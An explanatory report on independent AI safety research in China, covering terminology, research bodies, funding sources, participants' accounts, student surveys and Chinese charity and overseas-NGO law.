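# AI safety research in China outside the large labs: money, small independent groups and the effective altruism network

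## Who does AI safety research in China, and who might pay for it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In China, most of it happens in AI companies, universities and state-backed institutes. A few small groups work outside these and have to find their own money. The number of such groups depends partly on what counts as safety research, which is harder to settle in Chinese than in English.

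### What the terms cover

Frontier AI safety deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives as examples the development of dangerous pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) uses a broader definition that also includes narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering, but excludes low-risk ones such as the Go program AlphaGo.

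Alignment, in the strict sense, is the part of frontier AI safety that does technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Suppose a model knows enough chemistry to help someone make a nerve agent. Alignment researchers train it to refuse. Other frontier AI safety researchers study the same model in different ways. Evaluation researchers test whether it will help, robustness researchers look for prompts that trick it into helping, and interpretability researchers study its internal workings to find out why it answers as it does.

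The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". According to Concordia AI, "AI safety" in English means protection against harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, while "AI security" means protection of the systems themselves against attack and theft. A team that guards a model's files against hackers and a team that studies whether the model deceives its users can both accurately describe their work as AI *anquan*. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous, as does the translation newsletter ChinAI in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

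In official usage, "AI safety" has a third meaning, control over political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025 and that took effect in November. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for their models, updated monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write one set of sample questions, which tests whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project concludes that political security comes first in the official idea of AI safety.

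In China, the term "AI safety" covers frontier risks as well as compliance with domestic rules. The AI governance framework that China released in 2025 acknowledges loss of human control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a comparison of Chinese and foreign evaluations by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. CAICT found that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

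Any total is therefore almost meaningless unless the reader knows what it includes. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* quotes a vendor called BotSmart, which put China's "AI safety market" at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the figure is inflated, and BotSmart has an obvious interest in a large one. Concordia AI's count of research papers is much narrower. It includes only work on frontier models, and Concordia acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

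### The bodies that do the work

An independent group here is a research group that is not part of an AI company, a university or a state institute, whatever its opinions.

| Kind of body | Example | Independent here? |
|---|---|---|
| Company team | The safety department of ByteDance, the developer of TikTok | No |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | No |
| University group | Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab | No |
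| Think tank | CAICT, which sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Only if it has no state or university parent |
| Social enterprise (a body with a public purpose that earns at least part of its income) | Concordia AI, in Beijing | Yes |
| Student group | A campus reading group on AI risk | No; it teaches and recruits, usually inside a university |
| Individual | Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong | Unattached, but not a group |

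Safety work at companies is the hardest to see from outside. ByteDance has a new safety department, whose creation Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026. ByteDance had published safety papers well before that, but researchers based in the United States did the work, so Concordia AI left the company off its 2024 chart of where research groups in China are located. Companies also publish little. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result matching the specific model for 31 of them. The companies may have run other tests privately, so the review doesn't show how much safety work they do.

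Safety is seldom the main business of state-backed laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme. In an autumn 2026 essay, ChinaTalk credits it with roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. But the laboratory also builds its own family of models, InternLM, and this work competes with safety research for resources. Much of the rest of the published research comes from universities. In 2024, Concordia AI found 11 groups with a senior researcher behind at least three frontier safety papers, most of them at universities.

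Most think tanks in China have some affiliation with the government, according to 80,000 Hours. It describes one, the Intellisia Institute, as independent, but that institute works on international relations in general and so adds little to independent safety research. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new laboratory.

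That leaves Concordia AI as the clearest case of an independent organisation. Its staff, including Ng in *AI Policy in China*, call it a social enterprise, and the Carnegie Council podcast episode *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces it as independent. Much of what outsiders know about the field, including several of the figures above, comes from Concordia, which is itself part of that field.

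ChinaTalk argues that independent groups can pursue strange or unpopular questions for years before any government or company thinks them important, whereas a state-centred system is more hierarchical and puts more weight on credentials. But 80,000 Hours points out that Chinese institutes with government ties have a more direct route to policy than many think tanks in Britain or the United States. A researcher who mainly wants to change regulation might do better at one of those institutes.

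### Effective altruism and its donors

In the West, much of the money for independent groups came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. They compare causes by scale, by neglect (how few people already work on the problem) and by how much extra effort would achieve. Many early donors gave to cheap health measures in poor countries. Others reasoned that people not yet born count too, so an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, outweighs almost any present harm. AI looked like such a risk, and hardly anyone worked on it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, adds that safety from a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so whoever pays for it captures only a small part of the value, and markets supply too little. Philanthropists could fill the gap.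 Open Philanthropy, which drew most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began to make grants on AI risk in the mid-2010s and became a leading funder of the field. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Western philanthropists now give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, according to one writer's rough estimate in ChinaTalk.

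### Who could pay a Chinese group

The state is the most obvious funder, but researchers must apply for and hold its grants through a host university or institute, and independent groups are by definition outside these institutions. AI companies pay their own teams and could in principle sponsor outsiders, but a group that depended on a company's money would find it awkward to criticise that company's models.

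ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion in total, and observes that one or two with a serious interest in AI safety could fund a sizeable field. But giving on that scale is rarer in China than in the United States. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, against $557 billion for American ones. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 percent of the American total. This difference matters because AI safety research grew in the West with money from a few rich people who believed in it. Foreign foundations such as Coefficient Giving have both money and interest, but Chinese rules on charities and foreign nonprofits restrict how they can spend it in the country.

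Customers are a more promising source of money in China than they would be in the West, because regulation creates demand. Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a public chatbot, and a small industry sells help with the tests and paperwork. ChinaTalk describes one of the more serious firms, RealAI, which sells content filtering and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and also works on interpretability and loss of control. RealAI is an AI company, so it does not count as independent here, but a social enterprise could sell similar services. However, customers buy what the regulator asks for, and so far it has asked mainly about political and social content. Income from filings would therefore not be enough to pay for research into whether a model hides its abilities.

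The last source is the founder's own money, either savings or the salary from another job. It comes with the fewest conditions but runs out soonest. A ChinaTalk article by a writer who lived in Beijing describes worrying about AI as a well-paid career in San Francisco or London but "more of a hobby" in China.

### Why independent work is scarce

People who know the field disagree about the reason. A ChinaTalk essay attributes it to a lack of money. Its author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had almost no jobs to apply for. The essay traces the lack of money to the law, because the rules keep donors from funding groups even where the funds exist.

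Others blame culture. In *AI Safety in China*, a pair of forum posts, Lao Mein (2023) called effective altruism "a toxic brand" in the country and said that the idea of altruism itself put people off. One reader replied that the language barrier explained nearly everything and that a Chinese audience would be about as receptive as a Western one. Lao Mein proposed overpaying researchers and letting them tell their friends, which suggests that he also saw money as a large part of the problem.

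The scarcity of independent groups could also be partly deliberate. 80,000 Hours warns people who work on AI safety between China and the West that one person's mistake can set back the whole field, and advises them to build a network and avoid acting alone. Founders and donors who take that advice will start fewer organisations, and later. Universities and state institutes may also already do most of what an independent group would do, so that few people feel the lack of one. ChinaTalk says the state-backed work is valuable but cannot replace organisations that develop ideas before the state takes an interest.

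These explanations lead to different predictions. If only money is missing, a large grant with few conditions should produce new groups fairly quickly. If the law is the obstacle, there should be willing donors and researchers who cannot reach each other. If the obstacle is cultural, even well-paid posts should attract no interest. If universities and the state have taken over the work, their researchers should be studying much the same questions as independent groups do elsewhere. Caution is the hardest to detect, because there is no record of the groups people decided not to found.

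The available evidence only partly addresses these expectations. Participants have written accounts and answered surveys, but those who do so in English on Western forums are an unusual sample. Statutes set out what is lawful, but officials have discretion in applying them. Foundations' published grant records omit private gifts and may not show where the money was finally spent. In state budgets, *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a line for AI safety may pay for cybersecurity or content control. Counts of papers miss unpublished work and don't distinguish professors with a lasting interest in safety from those who wrote a few papers on it and moved on.

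## Why so few people do it: participants' accounts and surveys

Most explanations of why so few people in China work on AI safety come from people who have tried to do it or watched others try. Lao Mein, in forum posts from spring 2023, mostly blames culture, while Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay, blames money. Surveys can test only parts of both accounts because pollsters have mostly asked what people think of AI, not what they would do about it.

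### Lao Mein's posts of 2023

Lao Mein's *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) appeared in April on LessWrong, an English-language forum where AI risk is a constant topic. It responded to Western optimists who took China's proposed rules for generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought they were guessing about a country they didn't know. He wrote that effective altruists had spent more than five years on field-building in China (recruiting, teaching and translating to create a research community), but he could see no such community. Most members of the forums he looked at were expatriates or lived abroad, and they mainly repeated or translated Western ideas. He knew of one significant organisation, Concordia AI, which did only field-building, and one technical alignment group, whose founder paid for everything himself.

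A month later, in *AI Safety in China*, his best guess was that 10 to 20 people had a job in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. He thought fewer than 10 worked on technical alignment.

Lao Mein didn't say how he arrived at either number, and they look low. Concordia AI counted 11 research groups in 2024, a year after his estimate, which implies more than ten people even without students. In 2021, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors had written a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. Lao Mein may have left out academics for whom safety was one interest among several, in which case his guess covers full-time posts that the English-speaking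 network knew about. It also describes only spring 2023. By July 2026 Concordia AI had identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Lao Mein first attributed the gap to a shortage of people who were at home among both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. In the discussion under the April post, he put more emphasis on culture. He wrote that doing extra work for an employer wins respect in China, but volunteering for a charity looks childish because people whose time was worth anything wouldn't give it away. He made a similar argument about donating, saying that many Chinese people remember living on far less than they earn now. He had himself lived on $12,000 a year without much hardship, and saw no reason to give money to people better off than that.

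The contempt he describes is for altruism, not for worrying about AI. He thought AI safety sounded less strange in China than in the West, but that people in China talked about it, considered it briefly and forgot it. His coworkers usually found the subject interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid a lot. Then they went back to their tasks. So even if the cultural explanation is right, some people would do the work as long as they weren't asked to do it as a sacrifice.

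Lao Mein's proposal to overpay researchers follows from this. He wanted them to do open-ended technical work that other engineers would recognise as serious, such as interpretability. As word spread, the field would gain standing and expert opinion would shift. Policy would change last, because he thought the government listens mainly to Chinese experts. He cared more about this process than about the research results because he expected it to take a long time.

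When a reader asked how much money he meant, Lao Mein vaguely remembered that the best machine learning graduates of top universities started at $100,000 or more a year. He put competent graduates whom a Western company might hire at $30,000 or more. Ten graduates would cost roughly $300,000 to $1 million a year, before computing and overheads. Even $1 million is 0.4 percent of the lowest estimate of what Western philanthropists now give to AI safety each year. If Lao Mein was roughly right about pay, the difficulty was finding someone who wanted to spend the money in China and could get it there, not the amount needed.

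He also thought Western funders put off the people they needed. He wrote that some effective altruists wanted to hire only researchers who would never work on making AI more capable, and that Chinese researchers found this repugnant. Such a rule would make hiring difficult in China, where much of the safety research takes place in institutions that also build models.

Lao Mein would have benefited from a plan to pay newcomers well, because he wanted to enter the field himself. He had completed one semester of graduate study and planned to take online courses before asking for funding. His report of what his coworkers said is still useful, because they had no stake in the argument.

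### What his readers replied

One reader fairly complained that the April post offered almost no evidence, not even a link to a Chinese newspaper, and so gave outsiders little reason to change their minds. In May Lao Mein said he was planning a detailed post, with many citations, on why altruism and China were a bad match, but until then he had offered only personal observation and generalisations about more than a billion people.

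The discussion also showed gaps in his knowledge. He had begged his readers never to translate *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that has drawn many Western readers to LessWrong. Someone replied that a Chinese translation already existed and had fairly good reviews. Another reader asked which Chinese forums he had looked at. He named invitation-only forums with mostly expatriate members and conceded that he should probably look harder for native Chinese discussions. His finding that the field consisted of expatriates therefore partly reflects where he looked.

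The best counterexample came from a commenter whom *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a Chinese magazine, had interviewed about AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and, by the commenter's account, only positive comments. A few readers later contacted the commenter because they were interested in effective altruism or AI safety. The commenter also knew many young people in China who wanted to do good for the world, and objected that most people in the West don't think about such things either. The observation about young people bears directly on altruism, but it rests on the commenter's own friends and online contacts, and the commenter had not lived in China since 2015. The 100,000 views show that a mainstream Chinese audience will read about AI risk, which Lao Mein had not denied, but not that any of those readers would give up a salary for it.

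Other replies accepted that altruism has a poor reputation in China but explained it differently. One reader suggested that many families remember being cheated by clever people who claimed to act for the common good. On this view, most people distrust those who announce their virtue and expect status for it, but have nothing against someone who helps quietly. Others discussed reports that people in China hesitate to help strangers after an accident for fear of being blamed. Contempt for altruism itself would be hard for any organisation to overcome, but distrust should weaken if an organisation publishes its accounts, makes modest claims and pays its staff properly.

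The reader's claim that the language barrier is to blame is easier to test. If it is right, good Chinese translations and Chinese-speaking teachers should produce interest at roughly Western rates. The magazine interview is some evidence for this, and so are Lao Mein's coworkers, who grasped the problem as soon as he explained it. But understanding the problem didn't lead them to work on it, which shows the limits of this explanation.

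A Westerner who had done business in China thought that its leaders might be easier to persuade than Western ones. He wrote that most senior officials had trained as engineers and would engage more readily with an argument about complex systems than with an emotional appeal. Lao Mein made a similar point in May, writing that the Chinese elite thinks like engineers and takes ideas seriously. Better evidence that officials are somewhat receptive comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, which found growing signs of a significant shift in how Chinese scientists and officials viewed AI safety. It dated the first public concern among elite scientists to around 2020. In the podcast episode *The State of AI Safety in China*, staff of Concordia AI described the field as much more advanced than outsiders appreciate, though they have an interest in saying so. However, receptive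 officials can fund state institutes and write rules without creating any jobs at independent groups.

Lao Mein thought five years of field-building had produced nothing, and took this as proof that the method had failed. In another reply, a commenter who claimed long experience of China said that about ten people had been doing this work for a few years, with too little money and far too few colleagues, so the poor result showed that hardly anyone had tried. With so few people and no comparison case, the record fits either explanation.

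### ChinaTalk's case for a shortage of money

By October 2026 the debate had changed. Corvino, whom EconoTimes names as the writer of ChinaTalk's essay, argues that the main bottleneck is "not ideological but material". He often hears that China is too optimistic about technology to worry about AI, and also that China now takes AI risk very seriously. He sees some evidence for each claim but thinks both miss what happens in practice.

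His own observations of the would-be safety researchers he met in Beijing are narrower. People around them still expected them to find a "real" job eventually, and there was no established path to follow apart from underfunded doctoral places and a handful of posts. In off-the-record conversations for the essay, people also told him they were wary of donating because of corruption.

The rest is inference. The people Corvino met show that some demand for such jobs goes unmet, but not how much, and he was likely to meet the keenest candidates. He took a master's degree at Peking University's Yenching Academy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nick Corvino*. Before that, he researched AI governance under the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nick Corvino*. His statement that independent safety work has "basically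 no money" is not a measurement either, and EconoTimes points out that the available figures on research and donations don't show how much independent groups receive.

Corvino's earlier work complicates his thesis because it explains the shortage by beliefs. In 2024 he and Boshen Li, then a master's student at Peking University, noted that China spent little on dedicated safety research and suggested that optimism about AI might be the reason. The two positions can be reconciled, since in 2024 he was writing mainly about state investment and in 2026 about independent groups. But money and belief are hard to separate as explanations. Graduates who need a salary may lack funding because no rich person in China has come to believe in the problem, as the early Western donors did.

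Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the firm Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. When the head of the American company Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower progress at the frontier, the state newspaper *China Daily* described the proposal as a self-serving bid for profit. A funder who held the view Schaefer describes could pay for robustness tests but refuse to fund research into whether China should slow down. Ideology may therefore affect which safety questions get funded more than whether safety work gets funded at all.

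Lao Mein and Corvino give different main explanations, but both found people who would take a job in AI safety if one existed. Lao Mein's coworkers wanted high pay, while Corvino's acquaintances would apparently have been content with a proper career. Lao Mein also expected the government to ignore a well-funded project, whereas Corvino thinks it would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding, for legal reasons. One could test how much pay matters by advertising ten research posts in Beijing at an ordinary salary and ten at double, then counting the good applications for each.

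### What Chinese students and the public think

The most detailed survey is by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. In April 2024 they questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They recruited through "Treehole", an online platform that each university reserves for its current students, and paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). They collected WeChat IDs and checked IP addresses to screen out bots and repeat answers. About 60 percent of respondents were men, close to Corvino and Li's estimate for the two universities.

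They asked nine questions. Several closely copied questions that the pollster YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities had asked American adults in 2023. The table compares the Chinese answers with the American figures that Corvino and Li cite. The remaining respondents were undecided.

| Question | Students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 2024 | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov); 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) |
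| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2022) |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 31% worried, 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | Extinction "very likely" for 17%, "somewhat likely" for another 27% (YouGov) |
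| Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |

The students were clearly more hopeful about AI than the Americans and less afraid that it would end humanity. But a larger share of the students worried about AI in their daily lives, and they supported regulation at least as strongly. About 61 percent of them rejected the statement that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

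Students ranked risks in two of the questions. Among possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Among the risks that AI poses, existential risk got the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Students can hold both views if they think AI is unlikely to cause extinction but that extinction would be among the worst things it could do.

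The comparison with America is rough. The American polls covered adults in general, while the Chinese sample came from two of the most selective universities in the country, and the field had changed in the year or so between the polls. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" instead. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the wide gaps, such as the one on whether AI does more good than harm. In the 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled and close to the students' 80 percent.

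As Corvino and Li acknowledge, respondents may also have given answers that they thought safe. They had to provide a WeChat ID to be paid, and their answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States match the government's stated preferences. The questions on extinction and on machine intelligence are less political, so the low level of alarm in those answers is more credible. Li had interned at Concordia AI and at CAICT, a government think tank, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Boshen Li*. The background of the two researchers, if it mattered at all, would have inclined them to look for concern, but they found little.

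Other polls had similar results. In 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked a sample of Chinese people about a six-month pause. According to Corvino and Li, 27 percent supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), and under 6 percent supported one on all research into large models. But 91 percent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model that serves the public.

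*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey mainly about military AI, has the most recent figures. On a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour), about 865 Chinese respondents averaged 5.24 on four statements about the benefits of AI and 4.56 on four about its risks. The midpoint is 4, so respondents on average leaned towards agreeing with both sets. Their answers varied more on risks than on benefits. They agreed more strongly, at 5.49, that a machine must never decide over life and death without human control, but that statement is about weapons, and agreeing with it does not show support for alignment research.

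There appears to be no public poll of Chinese AI researchers from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is another survey by Zeng's centre, which Corvino and Li also cite. It covered students and scholars in AI-related fields, and 76 percent of them thought that "strong AI", a loose term for human-level AI and beyond, was achievable. The only other evidence is public statements by prominent scientists, who have to stay within what the Party allows. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that these statements are still informative, because many come from speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and that nobody promoted abroad.

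### Why concern doesn't settle the matter

None of Corvino and Li's nine questions was about careers or donations, so their survey cannot test Lao Mein's claim that altruism puts people off, or Corvino's later claim that people willing to do the work lack jobs. People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without giving anything up, but taking a job in AI safety may mean lower pay, an unfamiliar employer and an argument with their parents. A donor needs spare money, a trusted recipient and a lawful way to pay, and may give for reasons unrelated to fear of AI.

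Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, is worried about AI but continues to build it. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he writes that he expects AI to match his own work within a year or so and fears a future in which a few companies control the best systems. He continues because he thinks that if he slowed down, other companies would develop their models anyway and end his career in the same way. He wants to counter the danger by making advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and he particularly distrusts Anthropic. Liu would count as worried in a survey, but an alignment group might not be able to recruit him at any salary.

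Institutions can have the same gap between concern and action. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University scientist, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and he has said that investment in dealing with the risks should match the passion for development. Yet according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, his laboratory has not produced much safety research.

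A research field can also exist without much public concern. When Rethink Priorities polled American adults in 2023, they too ranked AI last among the possible causes of extinction, and nearly three-quarters worried little or not at all about its effects on their lives. The United States still had a funded AI safety field, because a small field needs only a few hundred people and a few donors. The 17 percent of surveyed Chinese students who saw AI as a possible threat to humanity come to about 178 people. If one in ten of them entered the field, they would roughly equal Lao Mein's guess, made a year earlier, for China's entire AI safety workforce. Average opinion may still matter indirectly, through parents, employers and the prestige of a job, but it cannot by itself explain why there were so few posts.

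The strongest support for Lao Mein's claim about altruism comes from data on donations. According to ChinaTalk, the World Giving Index, in which the Charities Aid Foundation compares countries on behaviour such as giving money and volunteering, has for years placed China among the lowest. EconoTimes reports an estimate by Tsinghua University and the firm Yishan Data that individuals in China gave 33.9 billion yuan in 2023. That is about 24 yuan, or a little over $3, per person, compared with around $1,100 in the United States. The Chinese estimate covers only gifts to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, so it excludes money that people give directly to relatives, neighbours or strangers.

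Low giving could reflect distrust of charities or contempt for altruism. In 2011 a scandal around a woman called Guo Meimei badly damaged confidence in China's large charities, and ChinaTalk describes it as one of many such scandals. The sceptics Corvino spoke to cited corruption, and he does not report any of them saying that giving was foolish in itself.

Large donors matter more to a small field. In China, 70 percent of the biggest philanthropists have donated to education, and scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, nearly a tenth of all donations in the Tsinghua estimate. The statistics don't list AI safety separately, and a little of the research money may already fund it inside universities.

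## What the law lets a small group and its donors do

Two national laws govern most gifts to a small research group in China. The Charity Law applies to mainland charities and their donors, and the law on overseas NGOs (non-governmental organisations) applies to foundations and other nonprofits from outside the mainland. Neither law mentions AI, so a group's options depend on its legal form, where it registers and where its money comes from.

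### The Charity Law

China's Charity Law dates from 2016. Legislators amended it in December 2023, and the changes took effect on 5 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China amends charity law* (2023). The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) contains the amended text and lists the development of science as a charitable purpose, alongside poverty relief, education and health. On its face, the development of science covers technical alignment research.

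A group that wants to become a charity applies to the civil affairs department, the branch of local government that handles nonprofits. The department has 30 days to decide, can extend this by up to 60 days in special circumstances, and must give written reasons if it refuses.

A charity also needs a fundraising certificate to appeal to the general public, and it can apply for one after a year. The original law required two years, according to China Development Brief's *CDB's Translation of The Charity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Until it has a certificate, the charity may approach people such as its founders, council members and ordinary members, or it can ask a charity with a certificate to run the appeal and hold the money. Officials can order anyone who appeals to the public without a certificate to return the donations, and in serious cases can fine them 20,000 to 200,000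 yuan. A group with one rich backer could avoid most of these restrictions by giving the backer a seat on its council.

Charities must file annual reports on their donations, projects and salaries. The 2023 amendment to the Charity Law requires these reports to cover cooperation with overseas organisations and individuals too. Since January 2026, the Ministry of Civil Affairs' rules on disclosure by charities, *慈善组织信息公开办法* (2025), have also required charities to publish information on their founders, main donors and managers within 30 days. The Charity Law protects the names of donors who don't consent to disclosure, but someone who supplies nearly all of a small group's money may find it hard to stay anonymous.

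Most of a research group's money goes on salaries, but researchers' pay should not count towards the legal limits on a charity's overheads. Foundations that raise money from the public must keep management costs to 10 percent of their annual spending, and ministries set the standards for other charities. The latest standards, the civil affairs, finance and tax authorities' *关于慈善组织开展慈善活动年度支出、管理费用和募捐成本的规定* (2026), count the pay of people who carry out a charity's projects as charitable spending. An office manager's pay might still count as overhead.

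Donors can get tax relief, but the Charity Law sets no percentages and leaves the details to the finance and tax departments. A company that gives more than it can deduct in one year may carry the excess forward for three years. Only charities on a separate official list can issue the receipts that donors need to claim a deduction, so donors to a newly registered charity may get no relief.

A charity can sue a donor who breaks a public pledge, for example one made on television or online. It can also sue over a broken private agreement, but only if the agreement was signed and the money was for poverty relief, care of vulnerable people or emergencies. Science is not on that list, so an alignment group with a private promise of three years' salaries could not rely on this rule if the donor stopped paying after the first year.

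Article 4 of the law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk quotes this sentence as part of the 2016 law, but legislators added it in 2023. China Development Brief's translation shows that the original Article 4 only required charity to be lawful, voluntary, honest and nonprofit. An official opinion on the amendment, in 全国人民代表大会年鉴 (2024) (the yearbook of the National People's Congress), says that it should help charities at every level serve the Party and the state. China had already gone years without an equivalent of Open Philanthropy by 2023, so the clause can't explain that earlier absence, though the Party already had plenty of control over charities.

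In practice, Party leadership means that a Party organisation inside the nonprofit has a say in its affairs. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *2026 年上海市社会组织工作要点* (2026) lists a larger role for Party organisations in nonprofits' major decisions among the city's priorities for the year. It is hard to say how much this would trouble three people working on interpretability, but it would matter more to a group that wanted to criticise government policy.

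### Registration and the supervisory unit

Under China's traditional system, a nonprofit needs two approvals. It must first find a supervisory unit, a state body in its field that agrees to sponsor and oversee it, and then register with the civil affairs department. Under the Yunnan science department's rules for science nonprofits in that province, *云南省科技类民办非企业单位管理暂行办法* (2012), for example, the supervisory unit reviews a group before it registers, when it changes its registration and before it closes. An official who sponsors an unfamiliar group takes on work and some risk, and gains little if the group does well.

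Some local governments have dropped the requirement for certain kinds of nonprofit. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市社会组织直接登记管理若干规定* (2024) lets trade associations, science bodies, charities and community services apply for registration directly. It defines science bodies as those that do academic research and exchange in the natural sciences and engineering. An interpretability group would fit, but a group that studied AI treaties probably would not. The treaty group couldn't easily register as a charity either, because for direct registration the Shanghai rules define charities much more narrowly than the national Charity Law does, as bodies that help people in poverty, illness, disaster or old age, or pay for schooling.

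A small group may need one approval or two depending on where it registers, and practice seems to vary even within Shanghai. In Fengxian District, the district science commission's *奉贤区科技类民办非企业单位登记审查与管理暂行办法* (2025) makes the commission the supervisory unit for science nonprofits and requires its review before they can form. The rules cite an earlier version of the city's direct-registration policy as one of their bases, so the district apparently saw no conflict between the two. In Chongqing, the Changshou District civil affairs bureau (2024) abolished direct registration ten years after introducing it and returned to strict dual approval.

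Organizations with conventional purposes are the easiest to register. The Hangzhou pharmaceutical company Tigermed set up a foundation that registered directly, with a founding fund of 2 million yuan, according to its charter (Tigermed 2026). The foundation helps poor people and patients, pays for schooling and responds to disasters. The charter mentions scientific literacy among the foundation's aims, but the permitted activities do not include research.

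The Ministry of Science and Technology wants research bodies outside the old state institutes. Its 2019 guidance on "new-type" research institutes, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见*, lets them register as nonprofits, public institutions or companies. Whoever founds an institute is responsible for it. The institute must have its own legal status and the facilities for its research, so a group of three people with laptops and rented computing might struggle to qualify.

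Recent national changes have done little for newcomers. In March 2026 the government revised its regulations on registering social organisations, but the main changes deal with mergers, debts and closures, according to LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026). Under separate Ministry of Civil Affairs rules, *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025), officials inspect membership associations every year, including the sources of their money.

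### What foreign foundations may fund

China's overseas NGO law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2016), took effect in January 2017. Its principal drafter was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. The police also register foreign nonprofits and oversee their work. "Overseas" means outside the mainland, so the law also covers foundations in Hong Kong.

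A foreign nonprofit can apply to the police to open a representative office if it has been active abroad for more than two years and a Chinese supervisory body approves. The police then have 60 days to decide. Each December the office must submit a plan for the next year's projects and spending, and it can pay for its work only through a bank account that the police have on file.

A foreign foundation with no office in China can fund a temporary activity there through a Chinese partner. The partner gets the necessary approvals, files the papers at least 15 days in advance and holds the money in its own account. The activity can last up to a year, after which the partner has to file again. The partner must be a state body, an official mass organisation, a public institution (which includes public universities) or a registered nonprofit, so a company can't do it. Foreign nonprofits may not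 fund profit-making or political activities.

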